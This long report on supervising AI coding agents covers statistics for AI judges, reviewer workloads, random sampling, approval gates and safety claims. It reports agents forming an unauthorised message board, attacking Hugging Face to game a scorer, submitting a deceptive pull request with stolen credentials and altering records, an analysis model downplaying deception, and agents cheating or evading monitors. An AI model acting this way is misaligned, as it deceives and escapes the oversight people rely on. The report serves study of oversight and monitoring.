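A judge that raises many false alarms can still show how common a behaviour is, because a supervisor can subtract the false alarms she expects. Let p be the true share of bad runs, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of runs that the judge flags is then:

flagged share = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives:

p = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

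In the example, the judge flags 5.93% of runs, so p = (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%. The company gets the right answer without knowing which flags are true.

The calculation is only as good as the two error rates, though, and for rare behaviour the false-positive rate has to be extremely precise. Suppose the company measured it on 1,014 harmless runs, the number that people had checked in MALT, and found 5%. Because of chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.7% to 6.3%. The table shows how much this matters when bad runs are rare and when they are common:

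| True share of bad runs | Flagged share | Estimate if f is 3.7% | Estimate if f is 5% | Estimate if f is 6.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.93% | 2.4% | 1% | −0.4% |
| 20% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 20% | 18.9% |

The estimate is good enough for most purposes when a fifth of all runs are bad, but when the true share is 1%, the company can't tell whether it has no bad runs or more than twice as many as it thinks. Its staff would have to read almost 50,000 harmless runs to know the false-positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points.

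The rates can also change when the judge is applied to real work instead of the test set. METR measured its judges on runs that were either bad or entirely harmless. It left out runs with other odd behaviour, and those could easily cause extra false alarms. MALT also can't show how common misconduct is, because METR searched for bad runs and produced many of them on purpose.

For rare behaviour, reading a random sample of the flags is usually better. If the company's staff read 300 of the 5,930 flags, they would expect to find about 50 true ones. They could then estimate, without knowing the false-positive rate, that the judge had correctly flagged between about 730 and 1,230 bad runs, or 0.7% to 1.2% of all runs.

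It leaves out the bad runs that the judge missed, which are much harder to count. In the example, only 20 of the 94,070 unflagged runs are bad, so a sample of 300 would almost certainly contain none of them. Finding none would still be compatible with more than 900 missed runs. The company therefore has to estimate the detection rate from transcripts already known to contain misconduct, and these include only the kinds that somebody has found or staged.

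### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited three outside researchers to study the logs. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, worked on contract for METR. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

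They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a message board without permission and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, puts their total length at roughly 10,000 novels. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 of model time (around $300 per transcript), which OpenAI provided free. They considered a similar investigation in that time completely infeasible without AI.

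Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, searching the transcripts and picking out passages for the investigators. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow. The investigators checked what they could, but a short message or a line of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of context, so they had to accept much of the analysis on trust.

The investigators know that some of the AI agents' analysis was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time wouldn't have made most of these errors.

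GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was investigating. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious pull request to Hugging Face, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the attacker had "approval from the board". This was the agents' own message board, so the approval had come from the attacker's fellow agents.

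If an AI judge plays down deception in every transcript, it distorts the overall account as well as individual anecdotes, because the investigators will see fewer of the passages that might have alerted them. They suspect that their account may make the agents look less deceptive, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were.

GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis also called for caution because the model had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have detected one. Greenblatt has pointed out that the agents they used for the analysis were about as capable as the ones they were studying. According to Mother Jones, he had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change.

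Other investigators could reduce these risks by including transcripts that people have already read closely and checking whether the judge describes them correctly. They could also have a model from another developer judge a sample of the transcripts, since Dubois and colleagues note that judges sometimes favour output from models similar to themselves.

### How complete and how independent was it?

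The investigators could read only the logs that OpenAI gave them. On their first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, covering nearly all the agents that had used the main message board.

To test how complete their transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. Any supervisor with two sets of records can use the same test. It can't reveal agents that communicated only outside the board, though the investigators believe such communication was a small part of the total. Agents had also altered some of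 the records, so parts of the transcripts needed checking against other evidence.

OpenAI also set limits on what the investigation could cover. It chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that they compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, which left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The investigators couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't test how it would behave in other situations.

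Critics say an investigation on these terms shouldn't be called independent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general account of the scope and terms. It also decides whether the same researchers get access after the next incident, which gives them a reason not to offend it. Some critics want a neutral body with powers like those of air-accident investigators, and laws that would require companies to cooperate.

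METR answers part of this criticism. It took no payment apart from the model credits, and it says that the report mentions everything OpenAI removed that was important to the conclusions. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they asked. But METR concedes that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

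The critics are right to object to the scope, because a company under investigation shouldn't choose which days and questions outsiders may examine. Their objection is weaker against the main findings, which embarrass OpenAI and rest on many messages and transcripts. What the agents did before and after the chosen period is much less certain, because the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of it.

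## Spend human review where it counts

The Hugging Face investigators had six days for about 1,300 transcripts. A team that reviews agents' ordinary work runs short of time every day, because the agents keep submitting more. It has to choose which work people will read and which will go ahead on automatic checks alone.

### What six reviewers can read in a day

Suppose the engineer's company has six reviewers who each spend eight hours a day on agents' pull requests. Together they have 2,880 minutes, so if the agents submit 120 changes a day, each change gets 24 minutes. At 200 changes a day, the reviewers can either spend 24 minutes on each change and fall 80 changes further behind every day, or keep up by spending 14.4 minutes on each.

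If reviewers keep spending 24 minutes on each change, 400 changes are waiting after five days, and they won't reach the last one submitted on Friday until the following Thursday. If they shorten their reviews instead, the problem is harder to notice because every change still gets approved on time.

Real capacity is smaller than this. Few people can read code carefully for eight hours. If each reviewer manages four, 200 changes get 7.2 minutes each. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) report that developers feel they must review all the code again after each fix, because the agent may have changed other parts. If 30% of changes need a second review as long as the first, a team with time for 120 reviews a day can handle only about 92 new changes.

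Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Hiring reviewers or buying better tools increases a company's capacity for oversight, but the gap narrows only if the company uses that capacity.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their early 2025 level. The paper's main estimate of the gain from AI use is lower, at 1.46 times, because some of the rise happened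 across the whole company for other reasons.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the typical pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 changed lines. The company coped mainly by moving review to machines:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
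|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers gave the extra work less attention than the old, though it doesn't prove it, since a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment.

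Careful review also stayed slow. Before the increase, 90% of the merged pull requests with a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review.

Despite all this, the usual signs of quality hardly changed. The merge rate went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

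This is decent evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence that it stayed the same. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, so it can hold steady while they let more defects through. Reversals depend on somebody noticing a defect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, and people notice and reverse 40% of them, or 20 changes. If the number of defective changes doubles to 100 but people read less code and notice only 20% of them, they still reverse 20, and the number left in the code rises from 30 to 80.

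Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. They also acknowledge that their measures don't capture incidents or code that has become harder to maintain.

The company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so its gain in output is probably larger than most firms would see. Thin review also occurs elsewhere, though. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Projects approved such work from newcomers faster, and with less scrutiny, than work from core members.

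### The shortcuts reviewers take

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. They reviewed its work afterwards, often with one of four shortcuts. The last column of the table applies each to the engineer's training script:

| Shortcut | Assumption behind it | How it could fail |
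|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent did what it planned | The plan never mentioned stopping a colleague's job |
| Read the test results instead of the code | Code that passes is correct | The tests never trained the full-size model |
| Skim the changes and the agent's explanation | A serious problem will stand out | A line that drops the last batch looks ordinary |
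| Trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | The agent knows more than the reviewer | The reviewer doesn't know the risks of a shorter number format |

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Reviewing every line offers little protection if the reviewer can't recognize a mistake. Another developer ran the same prompt through two agents and trusted the answer more if the agents agreed, although both may make the same mistake.

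The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations by people with too much to read. That is fair for throwaway prototypes, on which several developers let agents work freely, but less convincing for code that other systems depend on. One participant personally approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked.

Relying on test results is the most defensible of the four, provided people have checked the tests. One developer thought that with a complete set of human-approved tests, nobody would need to look at the code. But agents now often write the tests too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the reviewer then has to read both the code and the tests, because somebody has to check whether the tests capture what the user wanted.

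The interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through. The participants were also heavy users who mostly gave agents small tasks, and people who supervise longer runs may rely on shortcuts even more.

### People understand less of what they didn't write

Reviewers need to understand the code, and people appear to learn less about it by directing an agent than by writing it themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, while the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

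The students then answered 12 questions about their code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. Finally, both groups added features with only the chatbot to help them.

The agent group finished the first task faster and more accurately, but understood less of the result. The difference in comprehension was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by convention. The agent group then did slightly better at extending the code, but only because it started from more complete programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them.

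Students who pasted the task into the prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least. This is a correlation, and students who were already struggling may have been more likely to do these things. With the agent, beginners submitted code as accurate as stronger programmers' code but understood it less well. A manager therefore can't assume that someone who submits working code could review the next submission.

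The experiment lasted one session and used GPT-4.1, an old model by now. It measured students' understanding of one small program, so it can't show that professionals lose skills over the years. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites evidence on learning that is a little closer to that question, from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers had to learn a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the library's concepts and their ability to read and debug code.

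The problem may also be appearing inside AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One researcher's remark can't show how common this is, but a company that plans to rely on human review in an emergency should find out whether its staff can still do it.

### Late warnings and persuasive explanations

Even a competent reviewer can't prevent an action the agent has already taken. If an agent acts every ten seconds and a monitor's warning arrives thirty minutes after a harmful action, the agent will have taken another 180 actions. If the monitor starts only when the session ends, the agent will have taken all 720 actions of a two-hour session before anyone checks the first. At Anthropic's volume in August, half an hour covers about 670,000 decisions.

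The harm depends on what the agent did. The engineer can restore a file from an earlier version half an hour later, but if the agent cancelled a colleague's job, a day of unsaved progress may be lost. A merged change falls in between, because she can revert it, but other agents may already have built on it.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied such delays in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They applied three hazard analysis methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which are used to find accidents that can happen even when every part works as intended. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI among others, had no inside access to an AI lab, so they modelled a generic AI developer from public documents. They assumed it had sensible safeguards, including human review before merging.

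They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the published arrangements. Several concerned speed, such as whether a monitor with a 30-minute delay could keep up with agents, or reviewers with the volume of changes. Others concerned authority. For example, the public documents identify someone who can put a model into temporary use before an audit is complete, but nobody who can withdraw the model. A company may well have such a person without saying so.

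According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, OpenAI says its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. The monitor can still miss problems in the traffic it reads. At Anthropic, people review roughly thirty summaries a week. Both companies' monitors work after the session, so a warning can arrive after someone has merged the change.

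The account of Anthropic's monitoring may be outdated or incomplete, since by August the company also had a monitor that checked actions before they ran. Checking beforehand solves the delay problem for actions the monitor recognises as harmful, but people still depend on later review for the rest.

A company can hold each change until the monitor has reported on it, so that warnings don't arrive after the merge. This takes no extra staff time, and another half-hour seldom matters if a change already waits hours for a human reviewer.

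Help Net Security also reports from the same analysis that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation of a change before the code tends to accept the agent's account of what the code is for, then look for confirmation. This is called anchoring. Over time, reviewers also start to judge what looks normal by agents' code and tests, so they may stop noticing a mistake that agents make consistently.

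The researchers inferred these hazards and didn't measure how often anchoring misleads reviewers. But the precaution takes little effort, and both the healthcare platform and the Bun port withheld the author's reasoning from their AI reviewers. A human reviewer could read the specification and the code, write one sentence about what the change does, and only then open the agent's explanation. Any disagreement between that sentence and the explanation is a good place to look for faults.

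### Random samples

If people can't read every change, they can read a random sample. Suppose five of the day's 200 changes are bad and the reviewers examine 10% of all changes. Each bad change has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all five are left out is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The reviewers therefore have a 41% chance of seeing at least one.

| Share reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one of five bad changes | Bad changes that get through unread, on average |
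|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 4.5 |
| 25% | 76% | 3.75 |
| 50% | 97% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every bad change they read. If they recognise only 70%, the 41% falls to 30%.

A 10% sample therefore misses most bad changes, but it is a good way to find out that they exist. If agents keep submitting five bad changes a day, reviewers have a 93% chance of seeing at least one within a working week. After 20 working days, they will have read 400 changes and found about ten bad ones, from which they can estimate that between 1% and 5% of all changes are bad.

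The sample has to be random. If reviewers choose the changes that look interesting, or the agents can predict which ones people will read, the estimate no longer applies to the unreviewed changes.

### Risk tiers

Most of the reviewers' time should go to the changes that could do the most damage. The six reviewers might divide their 2,880 minutes like this:

| Tier | Changes a day | Review | Minutes |
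|---|---|---|---|
| High: permissions, the scoring program, shared training code | 20 | 60 minutes each | 1,200 |
| Medium: ordinary features | 60 | 20 minutes each | 1,200 |
| Low: documentation, internal displays | 120 | 24 minutes each for a random 10% | 288 |
| Second looks after repairs | – | As needed | 192 |

High-risk changes now get an hour each instead of 14.4 minutes, and the backlog doesn't grow. But nobody reads 108 of the low-risk changes each day, which is acceptable only if they really are low-risk. A fixed rule should therefore assign the tiers, based on which files a change touches and which systems it can reach. The agent shouldn't assign them, because it could misjudge the risk or learn that describing changes as minor gets them through faster. If reviewers keep finding serious faults in the random 10% of low-risk changes they read, the rule is putting changes in the wrong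 tier.

Tiers have another weakness, which Carlucci and colleagues identified in ordinary code review. Reviewers judge changes one at a time, so they can approve fifty small, individually reasonable exceptions to a security policy without noticing how loose the policy has become. Somebody needs to read the whole list of permissions now and then.

### Approval gates for what can't be undone

An approval gate makes sense when a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with deleting data, publishing a package or stopping another person's job. It prevents the harm, whereas checking a sample of actions afterwards only reveals it. But every gate takes up reviewers' attention. Fifty agents that each act every ten seconds take 18,000 actions an hour. If one action in ten needs approval, each of the six reviewers gets 300 requests an hour and will soon approve them without reading. If one in a thousand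 does, each reviewer gets three an hour and can consider them properly.

Some actions should be banned instead of sent to a person for approval. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Once written, a ban needs no human attention, provided that software enforces it and the agent can't edit it.

An approval request also has to give the reviewer enough information to decide. Carlucci and colleagues assumed that agents need approval for any command that doesn't begin with an approved phrase. If "cancel job" is on the approved list, an agent can cancel anybody's job, because the rule doesn't check the job number that follows. A better rule would let agents cancel their own jobs and send any other cancellation to a person, along with the job owner's name and the hours of work that could be lost.

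Gates tend to weaken with use. Help Net Security lists everyday decisions that each seem sensible, such as granting one more exception or removing a monitoring rule that has never found anything. Each one speeds up work but reduces the safety margin. If every exception expires after a month, someone has to decide again whether to keep it.

### Smaller changes and slower agents

Reviewers can also ask agents for shorter, simpler code. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks were consistently longer than the reference solutions. Some of that length is avoidable. Balepur and colleagues found that students understood their programs better when the agent wrote simpler code.

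Another remedy is to split the job into smaller pieces, as many of the developers in the interviews did to test each piece separately. But ten changes of 60 lines still add up to 600 lines to review, and a fault may lie in how two pieces work together, so one reviewer should read the whole series.

The last option is to slow the agents down. The company could set a limit of 120 unreviewed changes, and agents that reach it would have to stop opening new ones until the reviewers catch up. Output would fall from 200 merged changes a day to 120, and managers with a target like the one in He and colleagues' study would resist that. But they would have to decide openly whether to hire reviewers, improve the tests or accept unread code. Without a limit, tired reviewers read less, and unread code is merged without managers having decided to accept it.

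Not all work needs the same limit. Agents that write prototypes could carry on freely while those that change shared training code wait.

### Signs that review is failing

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. Six of them are especially useful for seeing whether human oversight is keeping up:

| Measure | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
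|---|---|---|
| Share of planted sabotage that the oversight system catches | It falls | An agent told to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted |
| Defects, sorted by how much review the work had | Defects become more common or take longer to find | Riskier work usually gets more review |
| Researchers' time | Review takes a shrinking share while output grows | Hours don't show how closely people read |
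| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | They become more frequent or severe | Better detection also raises the count |
| List of actions that agents may take without approval | It grows | Some additions may have good evidence behind them |
| AI's part in major decisions | People adopt its recommendations almost unchanged | Staff may understate how much they relied on it |

They suggest companies start with researchers' time, the permission list and a survey on major decisions, which are the easiest to collect. Tracking defects takes the most effort, because somebody has to record what kind of review each piece of work had and trace later faults back to it, but it comes closest to measuring what a supervisor wants to know. The measures are more informative together. For example, a company has more reason to worry if AI is taking a larger part in major decisions and defects in its work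 are becoming more common than if only one of these is happening.

The engineer's company could adapt the first measure to ordinary mistakes by planting faulty changes in the reviewers' queue, with a safeguard that stops anyone from merging them. It would learn little from planting only a few. If reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted faults in June and 8 of 20 in September, the drop could be chance, but a drop from 70 of 100 to 40 of 100 would be clear evidence that they were catching fewer.

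If 6% of closely reviewed changes and 2% of unread ones turn out to be defective, the closely reviewed changes were probably harder, and the review didn't cause the defects. To measure the effect of longer review, the company could take changes from the same tier and choose at random which ones get it.

None of the six measures shows directly whether people understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this with comprehension audits. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of work, such as a new training method, and question the people responsible, who would answer without AI help. Together, they would need to understand the design and the code's behavior thoroughly and know the results well. They would not need to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field struggles with that.

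If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that work, and hold any release that depends on it, until it could pass. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything. The researchers know of no published scheme for overseeing advanced AI that yet makes such a test a condition for continuing. They expect people who may be audited to check more carefully, and cite a 1990s experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did so.

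The idea fits the evidence from the students, whose working programs hid how little some of them understood. But a team can explain its design perfectly and still have a fault in the code, so an audit can't replace tests. An audit would also take time from the experts who do the reviewing.

### Which checks should stay with people?

There is a good case for automating routine checks. If reviewers spend three minutes per change on formatting, missing tests and outdated packages, 200 changes take 600 minutes, a fifth of the team's day. A program can do these checks in seconds and without fatigue. Chan and colleagues add that automation could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, and that companies can monitor agents continuously in a way human employees wouldn't accept. They also note that researchers might instead use the free time to make AI more capable, which would create more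 to oversee.

The case is weaker for checks that require judgement. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents asked to review code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. People who let agents write code and then review it may also lose the knowledge they need to notice when the agents fail. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, argue that current approaches to agents "do not support effective human oversight – they contribute to its degradation".

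Reviewing mainly finished work also has drawbacks. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company that sees its reviewers as a bottleneck has a strong reason to remove them. Review at the end suits research badly too, because a finished report may not mention the approaches an agent never tried or dropped too soon. In the shadow evaluations, a researcher who had checked on the detector agent on the first evening could have told it to test one of its rejected ideas properly.

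Wang, Yang and colleagues want agents to recognise such moments and offer people a choice before committing to an approach. Developers already do something similar when they draft a plan with the agent. Those whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did so partly to reduce the work of reviewing and repairing code later.

A few well-chosen human decisions take much less time than reading everything afterwards, though sceptics are right that a company that waits for people at every decision will fall behind one that doesn't. Sceptics also argue that agents may acquire good judgement of their own, but the agents in the shadow evaluations didn't yet have it. It makes sense to let machines do the checks that have a definite answer, and have people review a random sample to measure how often the machines are wrong. People should also choose the direction of the research and decide on actions that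 nobody can undo.

For her twenty experiments, the engineer could approve the list of questions before the first run and ask the agent to pause after the fifth to show her which ideas it plans to drop and the evidence against each. If an idea has failed only one small test, she could ask for a better test while computing time remains.

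## State what the evidence shows about safety

Suppose the engineer's manager asks whether the research agent is safe enough to run unsupervised all weekend. The engineer has test results, logs and several months of sampled reviews. Almost all of this evidence concerns work the agent has already done, so the engineer has to use it to predict how the agent will behave over the weekend.

A claim that an agent is safe covers everything it might do, including actions nobody thought to test, whereas a claim that code is correct is about something that already exists and that testers can re-examine. When the agent stopped a colleague's job, no test failed, because nobody had written one that covered other people's jobs.

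A safety claim also covers events too rare to turn up in a trial. An agent that deletes shared data once in 50,000 runs has a 98% chance of completing a 1,000-run trial without a deletion. If the company uses it for 100,000 runs a year, it should expect two deletions a year. The claim also has to hold in the future, when the machines may be busier or the agent may have new tools.

### Match the wording to the evidence

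People use several statements about safety almost interchangeably, although each needs different evidence:

| Statement | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no violation" | An account of which runs somebody reviewed, and how | Violations in unread runs, and those the reviewers missed |
| "Violations are rare" | A random sample of runs, a definition of a violation, and the share of violations that reviewers catch | Whether the rate holds for other tasks or models |
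| "The agent can't do this" | A restriction that software outside the agent enforces, and serious attempts to get round it | Routes that nobody has tried |
| "The agent wouldn't do this" | An understanding of what leads the agent to act as it does, tested where the action would help it | Situations unlike the ones tested |

The first statement is true even of a team that reviewed nothing, so it is worth little without the account of the review.

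Claims about what an agent would never do are the hardest to support. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks that to explain an agent's misbehaviour, outside researchers would have to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A company that has done none of this can still report what its agent did, but it has little basis for ruling out what the agent might do.

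### The rule of three

The second statement, that violations are rare, is the one for which statistics helps most. Let p be the share of runs that contain a violation. The chance that n randomly chosen runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the upper bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a sample with no violations would occur less than one time in twenty.

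If the engineer's colleagues review 3,000 random runs and find nothing, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of runs contain a violation. This assumes that they recognise every violation they read. If they catch only a share d, the bound becomes 3/(n × d):

| Runs reviewed, no violation found | Review catches all | Review catches half | Review catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
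| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

With 3,000 runs and a review that catches half of violations, the upper bound is 0.2%, or 2,000 violations in a million runs. This is a limit rather than an estimate, since the true number could be zero. A company that needs fewer than one violation in a million runs would have to review three million runs perfectly to show that it meets that standard.

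One confirmed violation in n runs, rather than none, raises the 95% upper bound on the violation rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or from 0.1% to 0.16% for 3,000 runs. Reviewers should decide what counts as a violation before they start, because they may be tempted to reclassify a single awkward case.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs are 100 repeats of each of 30 tasks, and the agent breaks a rule only on tasks where it finds the machine busy. The sample then amounts to 30 observations, which show only that fewer than about 10% of tasks lead to a violation.

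NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI runs a fast first screen on agents' activity and sends a random 5% of whatever the screen doesn't flag to an AI reviewer. This sample can be used to estimate an upper limit on the number of violations the screen misses. If it misses m violations in a month, the chance that none of them lands in the sample is 0.95ᵐ, which drops below 5% at m = 59. So if the reviewer recognises every violation it sees and finds none, OpenAI can be 95% confident that the screen missed fewer than 59, however much activity there was. If the reviewer recognises only half of the violations it sees, the limit is about 120.

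Frontier training runs and internal Codex use skip the first screen and go directly to the AI reviewer. OpenAI would need a separate sample of these to learn what the reviewer misses.

### A new model or task voids the bound

The 3,000 clean runs come from one agent on one mixture of tasks. If the engineer switches to a new model, she has no reviewed runs of that model, so the formula gives no bound for it. She may expect the new model to behave like the old one, but she can't confirm that from this sample.

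A newer model can be less safe than its predecessor. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was less honest about which actions it had taken than GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month earlier. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A bound measured on the older model would have been misleading for the new one.

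A low violation rate in short runs doesn't establish that the same model will have a low rate in long ones. Suppose the engineer has shown that fewer than 0.1% of one-hour runs contain a violation. If the risk is the same in every hour, a 100-hour run could have up to a 9.5% chance of containing one. The agent may also do things in a long run that it never does in a short one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company saw new kinds of failure that its existing pre-release evaluations had missed, paused access, and built new evaluations from those failures.

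When the engineer changes the model or the type of task, she should restart the count and keep the agent under tighter restrictions until the new sample is large enough.

### METR's 44 incidents

In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report on agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also says the agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

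Part of the evidence was a collection of incidents in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 of them:

| Source | Incidents | How they reached the list |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations | 18 | METR picked the most interesting cases of cheating after a quick review |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on its models | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every incident described in enough detail |
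| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same search |
| Companies in the assessment | 2 | They shared the incidents anonymously |

The list shows that agents sometimes exceed their limits deliberately. In 25 of the incidents, the agent also took some step to deceive, and in five its actions could have fooled even a user who looked more closely.

Nobody can calculate a frequency from the 44 incidents, because the number of runs behind them is unknown. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations but listed only 18 incidents. The large number of incidents from Anthropic doesn't show that Claude misbehaves more than other models, since a company that publishes more detail will have more entries. If the list grows next year, agents may have become worse or METR may have found more documents. METR acknowledges that companies could have missed or not reported much more severe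 incidents.

METR also notes that no agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. This is weak evidence that agents never succeed in hiding what they did, because an agent that had succeeded would probably not have appeared on the list.

An experiment inside Anthropic provides better evidence on that question. A METR researcher spent weeks there acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had seen the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models have to reason in text to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for them to evade monitoring as the researcher did. The conclusion depends on companies reading that text and on models continuing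 to write their real plans in it.

The report described the situation in February and March, and METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. The Decoder reports that in the Hugging Face attack that July, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. The delay doesn't contradict METR's finding, which assumed a company that was already investigating. But a manager who remembered only that agents "can't hide" would have expected someone to notice sooner.

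### When misbehaviour disappears from view

METR found the cheating it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring. It argued that if OpenAI caught and reported fairly open misbehaviour through its monitoring, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as a model seeking power or only pretending to share OpenAI's aims. METR credited OpenAI with not training against the model's reasoning text, monitoring internal use extensively, and sharing what it found.

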